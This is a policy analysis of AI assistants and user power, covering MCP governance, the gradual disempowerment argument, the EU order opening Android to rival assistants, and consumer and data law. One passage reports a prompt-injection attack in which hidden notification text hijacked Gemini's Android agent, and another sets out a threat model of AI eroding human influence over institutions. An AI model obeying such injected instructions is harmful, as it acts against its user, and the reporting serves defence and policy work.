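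The Linux Foundation already gives individuals votes in another of its funds, the OpenInfra Foundation, where individual members elect as many board representatives as there are Platinum members. The public can observe most board meetings, and no company may have more than three representatives. Individual members contribute to, support or take part in the foundation's work on cloud infrastructure, so they are probably not typical users. A similar rule for MCP might give more votes to engineers than to people who use an assistant at home.

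MCP also differs from the older cases. Spam filtering moved from open communities to large companies, whereas MCP moved from one company to a foundation with many members and a public process, which is an improvement. Gamba and colleagues are right that MCP's institutions formed early, about a year after release, compared with five years for ad blocking and eight for spam. But this could make the rules easier to change, since fewer people have built habits and products around them. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) describes the July 2026 revision as the largest since launch, with changes meant to make the technology ready for big companies. The specification can evidently still change a great deal, though large companies seem better placed than households to shape it.

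Anyone may also copy the specification and run their own software. This gives users limited protection, because most people use an agent that runs on a provider's servers, and the provider chooses which tools the agent can use.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gamba and colleagues are concerned with who controls a tool. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a much larger claim about whether economies, cultures and governments will continue to serve people. Their argument does not require an AI system to seize power. It runs as follows:

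1. These institutions broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also have to serve people because they depend on human work and thinking.
3. If AI does that work instead, people lose some of their deliberate influence, and institutions have less need to look after them.
4. Institutions already reward some harmful outcomes, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
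5. The losses reinforce one another. A company that grows rich from AI can use its money to influence laws and public opinion, which then help it grow richer.
6. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently, and might not be able to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, about 60% of economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

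Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing influence from becoming poor. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 to workers. If output triples and labour's share falls to 20%, workers still receive 60. They can buy as much as before, but their spending now directs 20% of the economy instead of 60%.

### Objections and replies

New technology has usually made people better off overall, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people other work, whereas AI could compete with them at nearly all mental work. Kulveit and colleagues also think people might fail to notice the danger and organise against it, because the companies that benefit would influence the same governments and media that people would need for their defence.

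*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this argument, and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption. The point matters because institutions would still need people if AI stalled while humans did much of the work. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that AI eventually become the more competitive choice for most work, even if progress is slow, so a pause would delay that outcome and only a lasting limit would prevent it.

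Redistribution could prevent poverty. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a path from widespread AI use to job loss and then to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It places much of the remedy late in that path, including making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a basic income or ownership of capital could keep people comfortable, but expect them to lose influence over economic decisions anyway.

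The weakest step is the assumption that institutions would neglect people whose work they do not need. Retired people do no paid work, yet they vote, and many governments protect their pensions. A defender could reply that pensioners live among workers and were mostly workers themselves, so they do not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. Countries with large oil revenues are a closer comparison. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it was already a democracy, and most of its adults still work. No existing country fully tests the assumption.

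### How far everyday tools support either argument

Most home assistants resemble recommender systems more than ad blockers. Their makers have controlled the servers, data and aims from the start, so users have had little collective power to lose. Home Assistant, like Firefox, gives people who disagree with the large companies an alternative.

Users have nevertheless won some changes without formal standing. Microsoft removed Copilot buttons, LG agreed to let owners delete a shortcut, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of complaints. These cases are evidence that users have some power even without the three conditions. They are weaker evidence against the claim about lasting power, since each company decided how much to concede, and OpenAI later removed GPT-4o again.

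Agents could also give users back some power. Few people could write a browser extension that reorders their social media feed, but Gamba and colleagues suggest that a person might ask an agent to write one. Platforms may try to block such extensions, so whether they work will depend partly on what browsers and operating systems allow.

Everyday tools are much weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment. Someone whose assistant dims the lights is just as useful to an employer. The closest connection is consumer choice, because sellers used to learn what people wanted from the product choices that an agent now makes for them. This could weaken buyers' influence if the agent favours its maker's partners, or strengthen it if the agent checks things that buyers have no time to check. People who lose skills would find it harder to take work back, but that does not show that institutions have stopped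 needing people.

### Documented changes and forecasts

| Claim | Status | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's redesign weakened ad blockers. | The new limits are documented, but the size of the effect is disputed. | Tests in which blockers stop as much on Chrome as on Firefox. |
| Large e-mail providers decide privately what counts as spam. | Documented. | Providers that publish their criteria or let an independent body hear appeals. |
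| Users have no formal standing in the governance of MCP. | Documented in 2026. | A voting seat for user groups, or a right of appeal. |
| Users rarely regain the power to challenge once they lose it. | A generalisation from a few cases. | Users who regain it quickly, or keep it for years without the three conditions. |
| Agents will follow the same path as spam filters. | A forecast about governance. | Maintainers who repeatedly side with users against large companies, and self-run agents that remain practical. |
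| Institutions will neglect people once AI does their work. | A forecast about society. | A large, lasting fall in labour's share of income, during which people keep their political influence and living standards. |

The last forecast is the hardest to test. The mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe begins only when AI has replaced much of human work, so if labour's share of income stayed near 60%, that would show the process had not started, but it could still start later. If the share fell, that would support only the first half of the argument, because governments might still respond to voters who no longer work.

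## The EU order to open Android to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has. The order sets some of the rules for how assistants connect to other software on Android phones in the EU, whereas users have no vote on how the Model Context Protocol makes such connections. Google must provide most of the access by 1 August 2027, but it has asked a court to annul the order.

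### The duty and the decision

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places special duties on the largest digital platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) concerns interoperability, the ability of products from different makers to work together. A gatekeeper that controls an operating system must let other companies use the same features as its own services, free of charge. It may take measures to protect the integrity of the system, but they must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them.

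Such a general duty can lead to disputes about what counts as the same access. The Commission can settle them with a specification decision, which sets out what the gatekeeper has to build. This decision is binding, but the Commission does not use it to judge whether the company has broken the law and cannot use it to impose a fine, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Fines require a separate case. The headline of Daring Fireball's June commentary, *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026), therefore incorrectly says that the Commission had found a violation. At that point, the Commission had published only preliminary findings and draft measures.

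About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. In *Alphabet specification proceedings*, its question-and-answer document on the order, the European Commission argues that Google gives Gemini almost exclusive access to many of the functions an assistant needs. Google replies that tens of millions of people already use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. Both statements can be true, because an app can answer questions without being able to wake on a spoken phrase or operate other apps.

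On the same day the Commission issued a second order, which requires Google to share search data with competitors.

### The 11 features

The order covers 11 features of Android. Google may require certification before an assistant uses five of them.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do with it | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open on top of whatever the user is looking at | No |
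| Always-on wake word | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even with the display off | No |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and other sensors | No |
| Google's on-device models | Use models such as Gemini Nano with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| Other on-device models | Install its own model and run it under the same conditions as Google's | No |
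| Background execution | Keep working when the user is not looking at it | No |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and have agreed to share | Google may require it |
| Context-aware intelligence | Make suggestions unprompted, such as showing a flight number when someone asks about it | Google may require it |
| Structured integration | Use functions that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Google may require it |
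| Screen automation | Operate an app in the background by imitating taps and typing | Google may require it |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Google may require it |

Structured integration covers Google's own apps. According to The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, a certified assistant will be able to draft messages in Gmail, manage events in Calendar, read and write text messages, and make phone calls.

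A rival assistant needs nearly all of this to compete. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, describes Gemini on Android as a loop in which the user calls the assistant, the assistant takes in the situation and then acts, and the phone supplies the computing power. If a rival has worse access at any stage, the user will notice. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the economic think tank Bruegel, called the April draft well targeted because it covered the same stages.

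Wolters Kluwer counts 12 features, not 11. The draft had 13, and the Commission seems to have shortened the list by merging some of them. The draft listed proactive suggestions and access to Google's own apps separately. The final version includes the first in its description of context-aware intelligence and the second in its description of structured integration.

Several general rules stop Google from offering access that rivals can't use in practice. Google may not require users to make a rival their default assistant before giving it access, and it may not add needless steps. When it gives Gemini a new function within one of the 11 features, it must give rivals that function at the same time. The order also applies to Android phones from other manufacturers, but Google has to do the work. Manufacturers don't have to add any hardware, so the wake-word feature is available only on phones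 that already have the necessary chip.

### Certification and the user's waiver

Suppose a small company wants its assistant to reorder a customer's groceries by operating a supermarket's app. That is screen automation, so Google may require the company to get a certificate first. The company can apply to Google or to an independent certifier, and must have an answer within four weeks. According to The Hacker News, the independent certifiers may not charge for this. Google may test whether the assistant:

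- checks again with the user before a sensitive or irreversible action;
- limits accidental disclosure of data;
- meets basic security standards for mobile apps;
- resists attacks that would make it act against the user's wishes, such as instructions hidden in a web page.

Google needs the Commission's agreement for any further tests, and Gemini has to meet the same conditions. The first test is an approval step, which would probably have to cover the grocery order because the assistant would be spending the customer's money.

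Some of the conditions are hard to measure. Wolters Kluwer quotes a requirement for "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let the assistant interpret what the user wants and act on it. An assistant with fixed commands might not meet that condition, even though it is more predictable. Services that do not use AI can request access through a separate process.

Google writes the terms for the independent certifiers and decides whom to approve, but its terms must be reasonable and treat applicants equally. It can suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users severe and immediate harm, and must then give that evidence to the Commission and the certifiers. Published accounts differ on whether Google can also revoke a certificate. The Hacker News reports that Google can withdraw its approval of an independent certifier but not a certificate the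 certifier has issued, while Wolters Kluwer lists revoking certificates among Google's powers. Google has complained that it needs authority over revocation, which suggests that The Hacker News is right about certificates from independent certifiers.

Users can also waive the certification requirement. Google must let them give an uncertified assistant, even one that failed the test, access to the five features, one assistant and one device at a time. It may not hide the option in the developer settings.

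For the other six features, Google cannot decide which apps may ask for access. It can require technical protections, such as encryption and keeping the app's processes separate from others, and the user still has to consent. If Google thinks one of the six is too dangerous to leave open, it can ask the Commission to move that feature to the restricted group.

The timetable gives assistants three months to obtain certificates before the main deadline:

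- By 1 February 2027, Google publishes draft terms for certification.
- By 1 May 2027, it publishes the final terms and begins to accept applications.
- By 1 August 2027, it provides nearly all of the access, as part of Android 18.
- By 1 August 2028, it lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, as part of Android 19.

Until the last of these, someone who prefers one assistant for music and another for messages may be able to call only one by voice.

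### From the April draft to the final order

The Commission published draft measures on 27 April and took comments until 13 May. It consulted the Open Home Foundation, which is behind Home Assistant, among others. The foundation's Android developer welcomed the result in *A big win for Android interoperability* (Nibeaudeau, 2026), claiming that Google must now open 11 features "to all". That is true of six of them. Google may restrict the other five, which is one of several changes the Commission made after the draft.

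| | April draft | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| Features with restricted access | None | Five |
| Who may check an assistant | Neutral third parties only, and only for apps on Google's Play Store | Google, or a certifier it has approved |
| Deadline for most features | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Deadline for simultaneous wake words | 1 January 2027 | 1 August 2028 |
| Public progress reports | Public versions of every report, including monthly ones | A public version of the final report on each feature, and of others if the Commission asks |
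| Technical method | Google had to open specified programming interfaces for some features | Google has more freedom to choose how it achieves the result |

Google therefore gained seven months for most features and nineteen for simultaneous wake words. The certification programme addresses a weakness in the draft, which would have let an assistant with no security testing operate a banking app once the user agreed. The last two changes are harder to justify. An outside developer can test a specified programming interface and complain if it does not work, but if the order specifies only a result, someone has to compare how well Gemini and its rivals perform. Fewer public reports make that comparison harder for outsiders.

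Wolters Kluwer explains the drawback with a distinction from political science between "fire alarms", which are complaints from people who spot a problem, and "police patrols", which are a regulator's own inspections. The final order relies more on patrols, which take more staff. The Commission plans to monitor Google for two years and will receive regular reports, so the order reduces outside scrutiny but not the Commission's own information.

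### Google's security objection

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, responded that the decision "threatens device security by granting external apps sensitive and powerful device permissions". He argued that phone makers currently vet deeply integrated assistants and that the order removes this protection. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two of Google's Android security executives, made the case more fully on 5 August in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They welcome the certification programme but object to three parts of the order.

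Their strongest objection concerns ambient data. Any app may ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without a certificate, and they point out that malware developers want exactly this access. The restrictions do look inconsistent here, because an assistant may need a certificate to turn on "do not disturb" but not to listen all day. The user's consent provides partial protection, depending on how clear the phone's request is.

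According to The Hacker News, Android requires outside apps to get the user's consent while they are in use, but gives Google's own services lighter prompts and fewer privacy indicators. The order extends this lighter treatment to rivals. Google could reduce the danger by applying the stricter prompts to its own services as well, since the order requires equal treatment rather than easy consent. It can also ask the Commission to restrict ambient data.

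Kleidermacher and Liderman also argue that the waiver would help scammers, who could talk a victim through turning it on. This is a realistic risk, since scammers already persuade people to install software that controls their phones. But without a waiver, Google and the certifiers alone would decide which assistants people may use on their own phones, and small projects would suffer most from a mistaken refusal. A plain warning before the waiver takes effect would help, but Google would have to design it so that the Commission did not see it as needless friction.

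The third objection, that outside certifiers can approve assistants without any oversight by Google or the phone makers, is overstated. Google sets the certifiers' terms, approves the certifiers and can suspend an assistant that endangers users. Google is right that it sees attacks across many phones that a testing laboratory would not see, but this is a stronger reason to share information with certifiers than to let Google make the final decision about its own competitors.

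Twelve security specialists signed the post. Several work for companies that test or certify products and could gain from stricter rules, though that does not make them wrong. The post also cites losses from scams, including an estimate of $442 billion in one year, but these figures cover fraud in general and do not measure how much more fraud would result from giving assistants deep access to a phone.

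The security company SafeBreach showed that hidden instructions in a notification could hijack the agent that Google's Gemini uses to control Android, with no malicious app on the phone. Google fixed the weakness on its servers in November 2025, before SafeBreach published the finding. The attack supports Google's claim that such access is dangerous. But it also shows that the danger does not depend on whether an outside company made the assistant, so testing every assistant the same way makes more sense than trusting only the phone maker's choices.

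The Commission replies that the order contains "robust safeguards" for privacy, security and device integrity. It points to certification and consent, and notes that EU data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, still apply. Walker's complaint about missing safeguards fits the April draft better than the final order, as The Hacker News observes, but the objection about ambient data still stands.

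### The court case

On 28 September 2026, Google asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to annul both orders. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director of competition, said the Android decision would "weaken vital security protections", according to The Business Times' *Google challenges EU orders to open up to AI, search engine rivals*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, had recorded no further step in the Android case by 2 December.

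The law firm Macfarlanes expects Google to argue that deep access for outside assistants creates security weaknesses and makes phones work less well. Google has also asked for a temporary suspension, but according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), press reports suggest it would cover only the search data. A suspension requires urgent and irreparable harm, which is easier to argue for search data because Google cannot recall data it has already shared. If the reports are right, Google still has to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February while the case continues. A victory for Google could help other gatekeepers resist similarly detailed orders.

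### Apple's new Siri

Article 6(7) also applies to Apple's iOS. When Apple launched iOS 27, it kept its new version of Siri out of the EU because of a dispute over the DMA. Article 6(7) allows Apple to offer an assistant, but requires it to let rivals use any operating system feature that Siri uses. The more deeply the new Siri is built into the iPhone, the more Apple would have to open to rivals.

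Apple objected to this kind of access in May, when it told the Commission that the draft Android measures would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". Apple (2026) names accidental recording by assistants that listen for a wake word, access to personal data, and actions in apps and system settings. It also sees conflicts with EU cybersecurity law. Apple was writing about a competitor's system, but iPhones would face the same risks.

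The Commission had already addressed such arguments in March 2025, in a specification decision on how iOS works with other companies' connected devices. It held that Apple could not choose which companies benefit from Article 6(7), and that only protecting the system's integrity could justify a restriction. It did not accept distrust of outside companies as a reason, because nobody can verify whether that distrust is justified.

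The Android order is more flexible than the Apple decision because it lets Google test competitors before they use the most powerful features. Wolters Kluwer finds the two hard to reconcile and suggests that the Commission sees agents as riskier than connected devices. Allowing similar tests on iOS would address much of Apple's objection to letting rival assistants act in apps, but less of its objection to letting them listen constantly.

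Apple's choice left iPhone owners in the EU without the new Siri at launch. Rivals gained little from this, because the duty covers features that the gatekeeper itself has or uses. The commentator at Daring Fireball argues from the Android draft that officials without technical training should not design complex systems. The final order partly avoids that problem by specifying more results and fewer methods, but this makes it harder to enforce.

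### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

European regulators have also used ordinary competition law to protect access for AI services. Meta stopped rival assistants from using WhatsApp's business interface, through which companies offer services in the app. Italy's competition authority imposed interim measures in December 2025. On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access, after finding that Meta appeared to have abused a dominant position. The Commission had not reached a final decision as of 5 November, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *What's Happening In Digital Markets Competition Regulation?* (2026).

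The WhatsApp order is a temporary measure against one company's conduct, and the Commission would have to prove abuse before making a final finding. Under the DMA, it does not have to show that Google harmed competition before telling it what to build. Both orders have the same practical limit. The WhatsApp order lets rival assistants return but does not let people remove the Meta AI button.

### What Android users would gain

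The order helps most with the fourth part of user control, the ability to replace a tool. Android users can already install another assistant, but that assistant cannot do everything Gemini does. By August 2027, it should come much closer to matching Gemini.

Equal access could make a rival assistant useful enough to justify the work of switching, though the order does not reduce that work, because memories and automations stay with the old assistant. Many people may still not switch. Phone makers remain free to preinstall assistants, choose the defaults and sell that position. In the search-engine experiment by Allcott and colleagues, making people choose had much less effect than changing the default. Britain's CMA has proposed going further than the EU order by including AI assistants on the screens that regularly ask Android and Chrome users to choose a search service, according to Macfarlanes.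 That proposal was still a draft in November.

Users would also have more ways to control their phones. Someone whose speech Gemini recognises poorly could activate a different assistant by voice and have it operate the same apps. Rivals may run their own models on the phone, so they could also offer simple commands that work without a server.

The order does less to help users know what an assistant is doing or stop it. Certified assistants, including Gemini, would have to check with the user before irreversible actions if Google makes this a condition of certification, but a user who waives certification gives up that assurance. An app can hide sensitive screens from an assistant operating it, so a bank could hide account details. The published description of the order does not mention a common record of what each assistant saw and did, so someone with three assistants might have to look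 in three places to find out which one sent a message.

The order does almost nothing for people who want no assistant. They can refuse rival assistants access, since each one needs their consent, but the order gives them no right to remove Gemini or prevent an update from adding AI functions. It also does not bring back Google Assistant for those who preferred it.

The order also lets more companies ask to listen, watch the screen or read messages. A user who has agreed to several of these requests may stop reading them. Companies need consent only from the phone's owner, though a microphone that is always on also records visitors and family members.

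## Legal duties of makers and deployers

The Android order mainly gives rights to rival companies. People whose own assistant makes a bad decision, changes or shuts down have to rely on a mix of product, consumer and data law. The EU has the most detailed rules, and several authorities share enforcement. Some are directives, which each member state writes into its own law, so details vary between countries.

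| EU rule | Who owes the duty | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, human oversight | The system's developer and the organisation that uses it | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | National authorities or the Commission's AI Office |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), automated decisions | The organisation responsible for the decision | Since 25 May 2018 | Data protection authorities and courts |
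| Cyber Resilience Act, support periods | The manufacturer | From 11 December 2027 | National authorities |
| Sale of Goods Directive | The seller, often a shop | Since 1 January 2022 | The buyer, through the courts, and consumer authorities |
| Digital Content Directive | The supplier of the digital service | Since 1 January 2022 | The same |
| Data Act, connected products | The company holding the data, and the manufacturer | Since 12 September 2025, with a design duty a year later | National authorities |
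| Data Act, cloud switching | The cloud provider | Since 12 September 2025, with no switching charges from 12 January 2027 | National authorities |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Any business that deals with consumers | Since 2007, with new rules on updates since 27 September 2026 | Consumer authorities and courts |
| Digital Fairness Act | Any business that deals with consumers | Not yet law | National authorities, and the Commission in large cross-border cases |

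### Can a person overrule the AI?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that the developer's instructions should help these people decide when to intervene.

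A stop button is little help to someone who does not notice the assistant's mistake. In the puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave, people's confidence hardly fell when the assistant gave them more wrong answers. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers this problem, but an inspector will find it much harder to check users' awareness than to check for a stop button.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. If a developer has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant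 date, the developer can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design.

Few household assistants count as high-risk. Tasks such as dimming a lamp or drafting a letter fall outside the listed fields. An AI component in a product can also be high-risk, but only if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside safety assessment. The European Union narrowed this category in the 2026 amendment, under which functions intended solely for assistance, automation or convenience are not safety functions. Software that shuts off a gas boiler when it detects a leak might qualify, but an assistant that lowers the heating on request normally would not. A maker cannot avoid the rule just by calling a component a convenience, because the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people or property.

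The Act also does not treat people who use AI privately as deployers, so nobody has the oversight role when AI is used at home. But an employer that starts using a general office assistant to rank job applicants may turn it into a high-risk system and take on the developer's duties as well as its own as a deployer.

Since 2 August 2026, developers of home assistants have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the postponement did not affect this duty. The duty does not help people stop or overrule the assistant.

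Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars organisations from making a decision about someone solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

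An insurer that automatically cancelled someone's cover because of data from a smart lock would probably fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. A thermostat that picks 19 degrees would not, because the effect is too small. The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a human really reviews each decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this exception in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when companies may automate decisions for a contract.

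### How long must the product work?

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software and can connect to other devices or networks. The manufacturer must fix weaknesses throughout a support period, which it sets based on how long people can reasonably expect to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life. The manufacturer must also state at the time of purchase the month and year when support will end. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff could not find this date for most of the American products they checked.

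These duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), which reproduces the provision. The duty to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026. Products placed on the EU market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the support-period requirement unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially. The date applies to each unit separately, so buyers of two identical speakers can have different rights if one speaker was placed on the market before that date and the other after it.

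The Act covers the security of the servers a product needs, but the manufacturer may still close them during the support period. A smart speaker could therefore receive every security fix for five years but be unable to answer questions for three of them.

The Act helps people who want security fixes without new AI functions, because manufacturers must provide the two separately where technically feasible. Windows users who pause all updates to keep their computers unchanged currently miss the security fixes too. The phrase "technically feasible" gives manufacturers some room to combine them, particularly when a fix depends on a newer version of the whole system.

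The Sale of Goods Directive comes closer to protecting the digital service that comes with a product. If a purchase includes a continuing digital service, the seller is responsible for faults in it for at least two years after delivery, or longer if the contract promises a longer service. Spain allows three years, and the Netherlands links the period to how long buyers can expect the product to last. The buyer can ask for a repair or replacement, then for a price reduction or refund. If the manufacturer shuts down an assistant, the shop cannot restart it, so in practice the buyer would be asking for a price reduction or refund. Since 27 September 2026, sellers have also had to tell buyers the minimum period of software updates, but only if the manufacturer has supplied that information.

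American buyers have less protection. The Magnuson–Moss Warranty Act of 1975 does not require manufacturers to offer a warranty. A manufacturer that gives a written warranty must set out the terms clearly and, for products costing more than $15, make them available before the sale. It also cannot exclude the implied warranty, a promise under state law that goods are fit for their ordinary use. But if the written warranty is a limited one, the manufacturer can usually restrict the implied warranty to the same period, often a year for electronics. Buyers can sue under the Act, and the FTC can enforce it.

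The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. In 2016 Nest closed the service behind Revolv, a $300 hub for controlling home devices, and the hubs stopped working. FTC staff investigated whether this was unfair to customers but closed the case without action, partly because Nest had sold few hubs and was offering refunds. The case shows that the FTC may treat a complete shutdown as a legal problem, but it gives owners no general right to a refund.

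Some states have considered disclosure rules. Two bills in the 2025–2026 session of the Massachusetts legislature proposed that makers of connected devices state how long they would provide updates and warn owners before support ended. Consumer groups, including Consumer Reports, had published a similar model bill in 2025. Such laws would help buyers compare products, but a manufacturer could comply while promising only one year of updates.

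### Can I take my data and leave?

The EU's Data Act gives people a right to the data that their connected products generate. The company holding the data must give it to them free of charge and, on request, pass it to another company. Manufacturers must also design products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can get this data directly, where that is relevant and technically feasible. Many of these duties do not apply to products made by small companies.

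The EU Data Act covers assistants when they interact with a connected product. It would normally cover the record of a request to turn off the bedroom lamp, but not a conversation about what to cook. A company can also withhold conclusions from its own analysis, such as a prediction of when someone goes to bed. The GDPR gives people a separate right to a portable copy of personal data they have provided, which can include conversations.

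Neither law requires the new assistant to be able to interpret the file. These rights mostly help users restore memory and preferences, which took only two of the 15 hours in the earlier switching example.

The Data Act also bars gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act from receiving product data through this route, to stop the largest companies from accumulating more data. As a result, someone who leaves a small maker's assistant for Gemini cannot use the right to move that data to Google.

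EU rules give businesses more help with changing cloud providers. A customer can be required to give at most two months' notice, and the old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027 providers may not charge for switching, though they can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. A firm that runs its own AI service on rented computers could use these rules, but its prompts may still work less well on a different model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing some of the switching duties for custom-made services and smaller providers.

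### May a maker add AI or steer people into it?

The Digital Content Directive covers digital services that people pay for or exchange personal data for, such as an office subscription or an assistant account. A supplier may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it working properly if the contract gives a valid reason, the customer pays nothing extra and the supplier explains the change clearly. If the change makes the service noticeably worse, the supplier must give reasonable notice, and the customer has 30 days to leave without charge. The customer loses that right if the supplier lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. Suppliers would have to tell customers that this version exists, and Microsoft allegedly failed to do so in the Australian subscription case.

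Software that comes as part of a physical product falls under the Sale of Goods Directive instead, which has no equivalent rule on changes. If it is unclear whether a service belongs to the sale, the law presumes that it does. A person may therefore have a clearer right to object when a company changes a word processor they subscribe to than when it changes the assistant inside a speaker they own.

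Since 27 September 2026, two rules added to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive have barred companies from presenting an update as necessary when it only adds or improves functions, and from hiding that an update will make a product work less well. A company can still add an assistant under these rules if it describes the update honestly.

Other EU rules against manipulative design apply only to online platforms and exempt practices that consumer and data protection law already cover (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). To close this gap, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would ban any business with an online interface from using designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into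 force. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in the large cross-border cases it handles itself.

The proposed list of banned practices includes default options that consumers have to reject, such as pre-ticked boxes and items added to a shopping basket, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026). These examples concern purchases, so the ban might do little about a free AI assistant that an update turns on. A paid AI plan that a company adds to a subscription would be closer to the examples.

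The proposal would also give people a legal right to turn off features that encourage compulsive use. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the Irish law firm William Fry, notes that these include persistent prompts to keep talking to a chatbot. People would not gain a right to turn off the chatbot itself.

The most direct rule for agents is in Article 26. When people first use an agent that can make purchases, they would have to choose whether it must:

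- ask before every purchase;
- ask only in cases they define, such as above a maximum price;
- buy without asking.

Users could change at any time which purchases an agent may make without asking. If the agent's provider earns a commission or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose it and ask before buying, whatever the user had chosen. Someone who lets an agent buy coffee for up to €15 without asking would still be asked if the roaster was paying the provider. The law firm William Fry points out that a shop's own assistant always has an interest in selling the shop's products. If that counts as a conflict of interest, Alexa+ would have to ask before every order from Amazon.

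The proposal does not settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction, so the answer would depend on 27 national legal systems. It also does not clearly cover a shop that hides instructions on a page to mislead an agent, and does not require shops to give agents access. American courts are dealing with the question of access. In August 2026 an appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. The court held that, on the evidence before it, the user directing the agent, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's systems under a federal computer misuse law.

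### A smart speaker bought in 2026

Suppose a household in an EU country with the two-year minimum buys a speaker from a shop for €120 on 1 December 2026. The manufacturer first supplied that unit to the EU market in October. In March 2029 an update installs a new assistant, and on 30 June the manufacturer closes the old service. The new assistant cannot control the household's lamps or run some of its routines.

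| Loss | Remedy in the EU | Remedy in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker no longer does what it did when sold. | Probably none after 1 December 2028, unless the contract promised a longer service. | Usually none once the warranty has ended. The FTC or a state might act if the maker misled buyers. |
| The maker changes the assistant without the household's agreement. | If the assistant has a separate contract, notice and a right to leave. There is no refund if it was free. | Depends mainly on the maker's terms. |
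| Security updates for the speaker stop. | Probably none, because the unit predates the new duty. | None, unless the maker promised them for longer. |
| The household needs its device data and past requests. | Yes, a free copy, while the company still holds the data. | A copy of personal data in some states. |
| Routines have to be rebuilt by hand. | None. | None. |
| The lamps need replacing. | Usually none, because the lamps themselves have no fault. | Usually none. |
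| The maker called the update necessary when it only added functions. | Yes, through a consumer authority or a claim for any loss. | Possibly, as a deceptive practice. |
| The new assistant misunderstands requests. | No right under Article 14. If the Digital Fairness Act passes, a choice to confirm purchases. | No general right to overrule it. |

If the household expected the speaker to last eight years, it has had 31 of the expected 96 months of use. The unused months account for about €81 of the price, and the household probably has to bear that loss.

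A neighbour who buys the same model in January 2028 is better off, provided the manufacturer first supplied that unit after 11 December 2027. The shop remains responsible for faults until January 2030, so when both households lose the service in June 2029, the neighbour, unlike the first household, probably has a good claim for the lost functions. The manufacturer must also provide security updates for five years in most cases.

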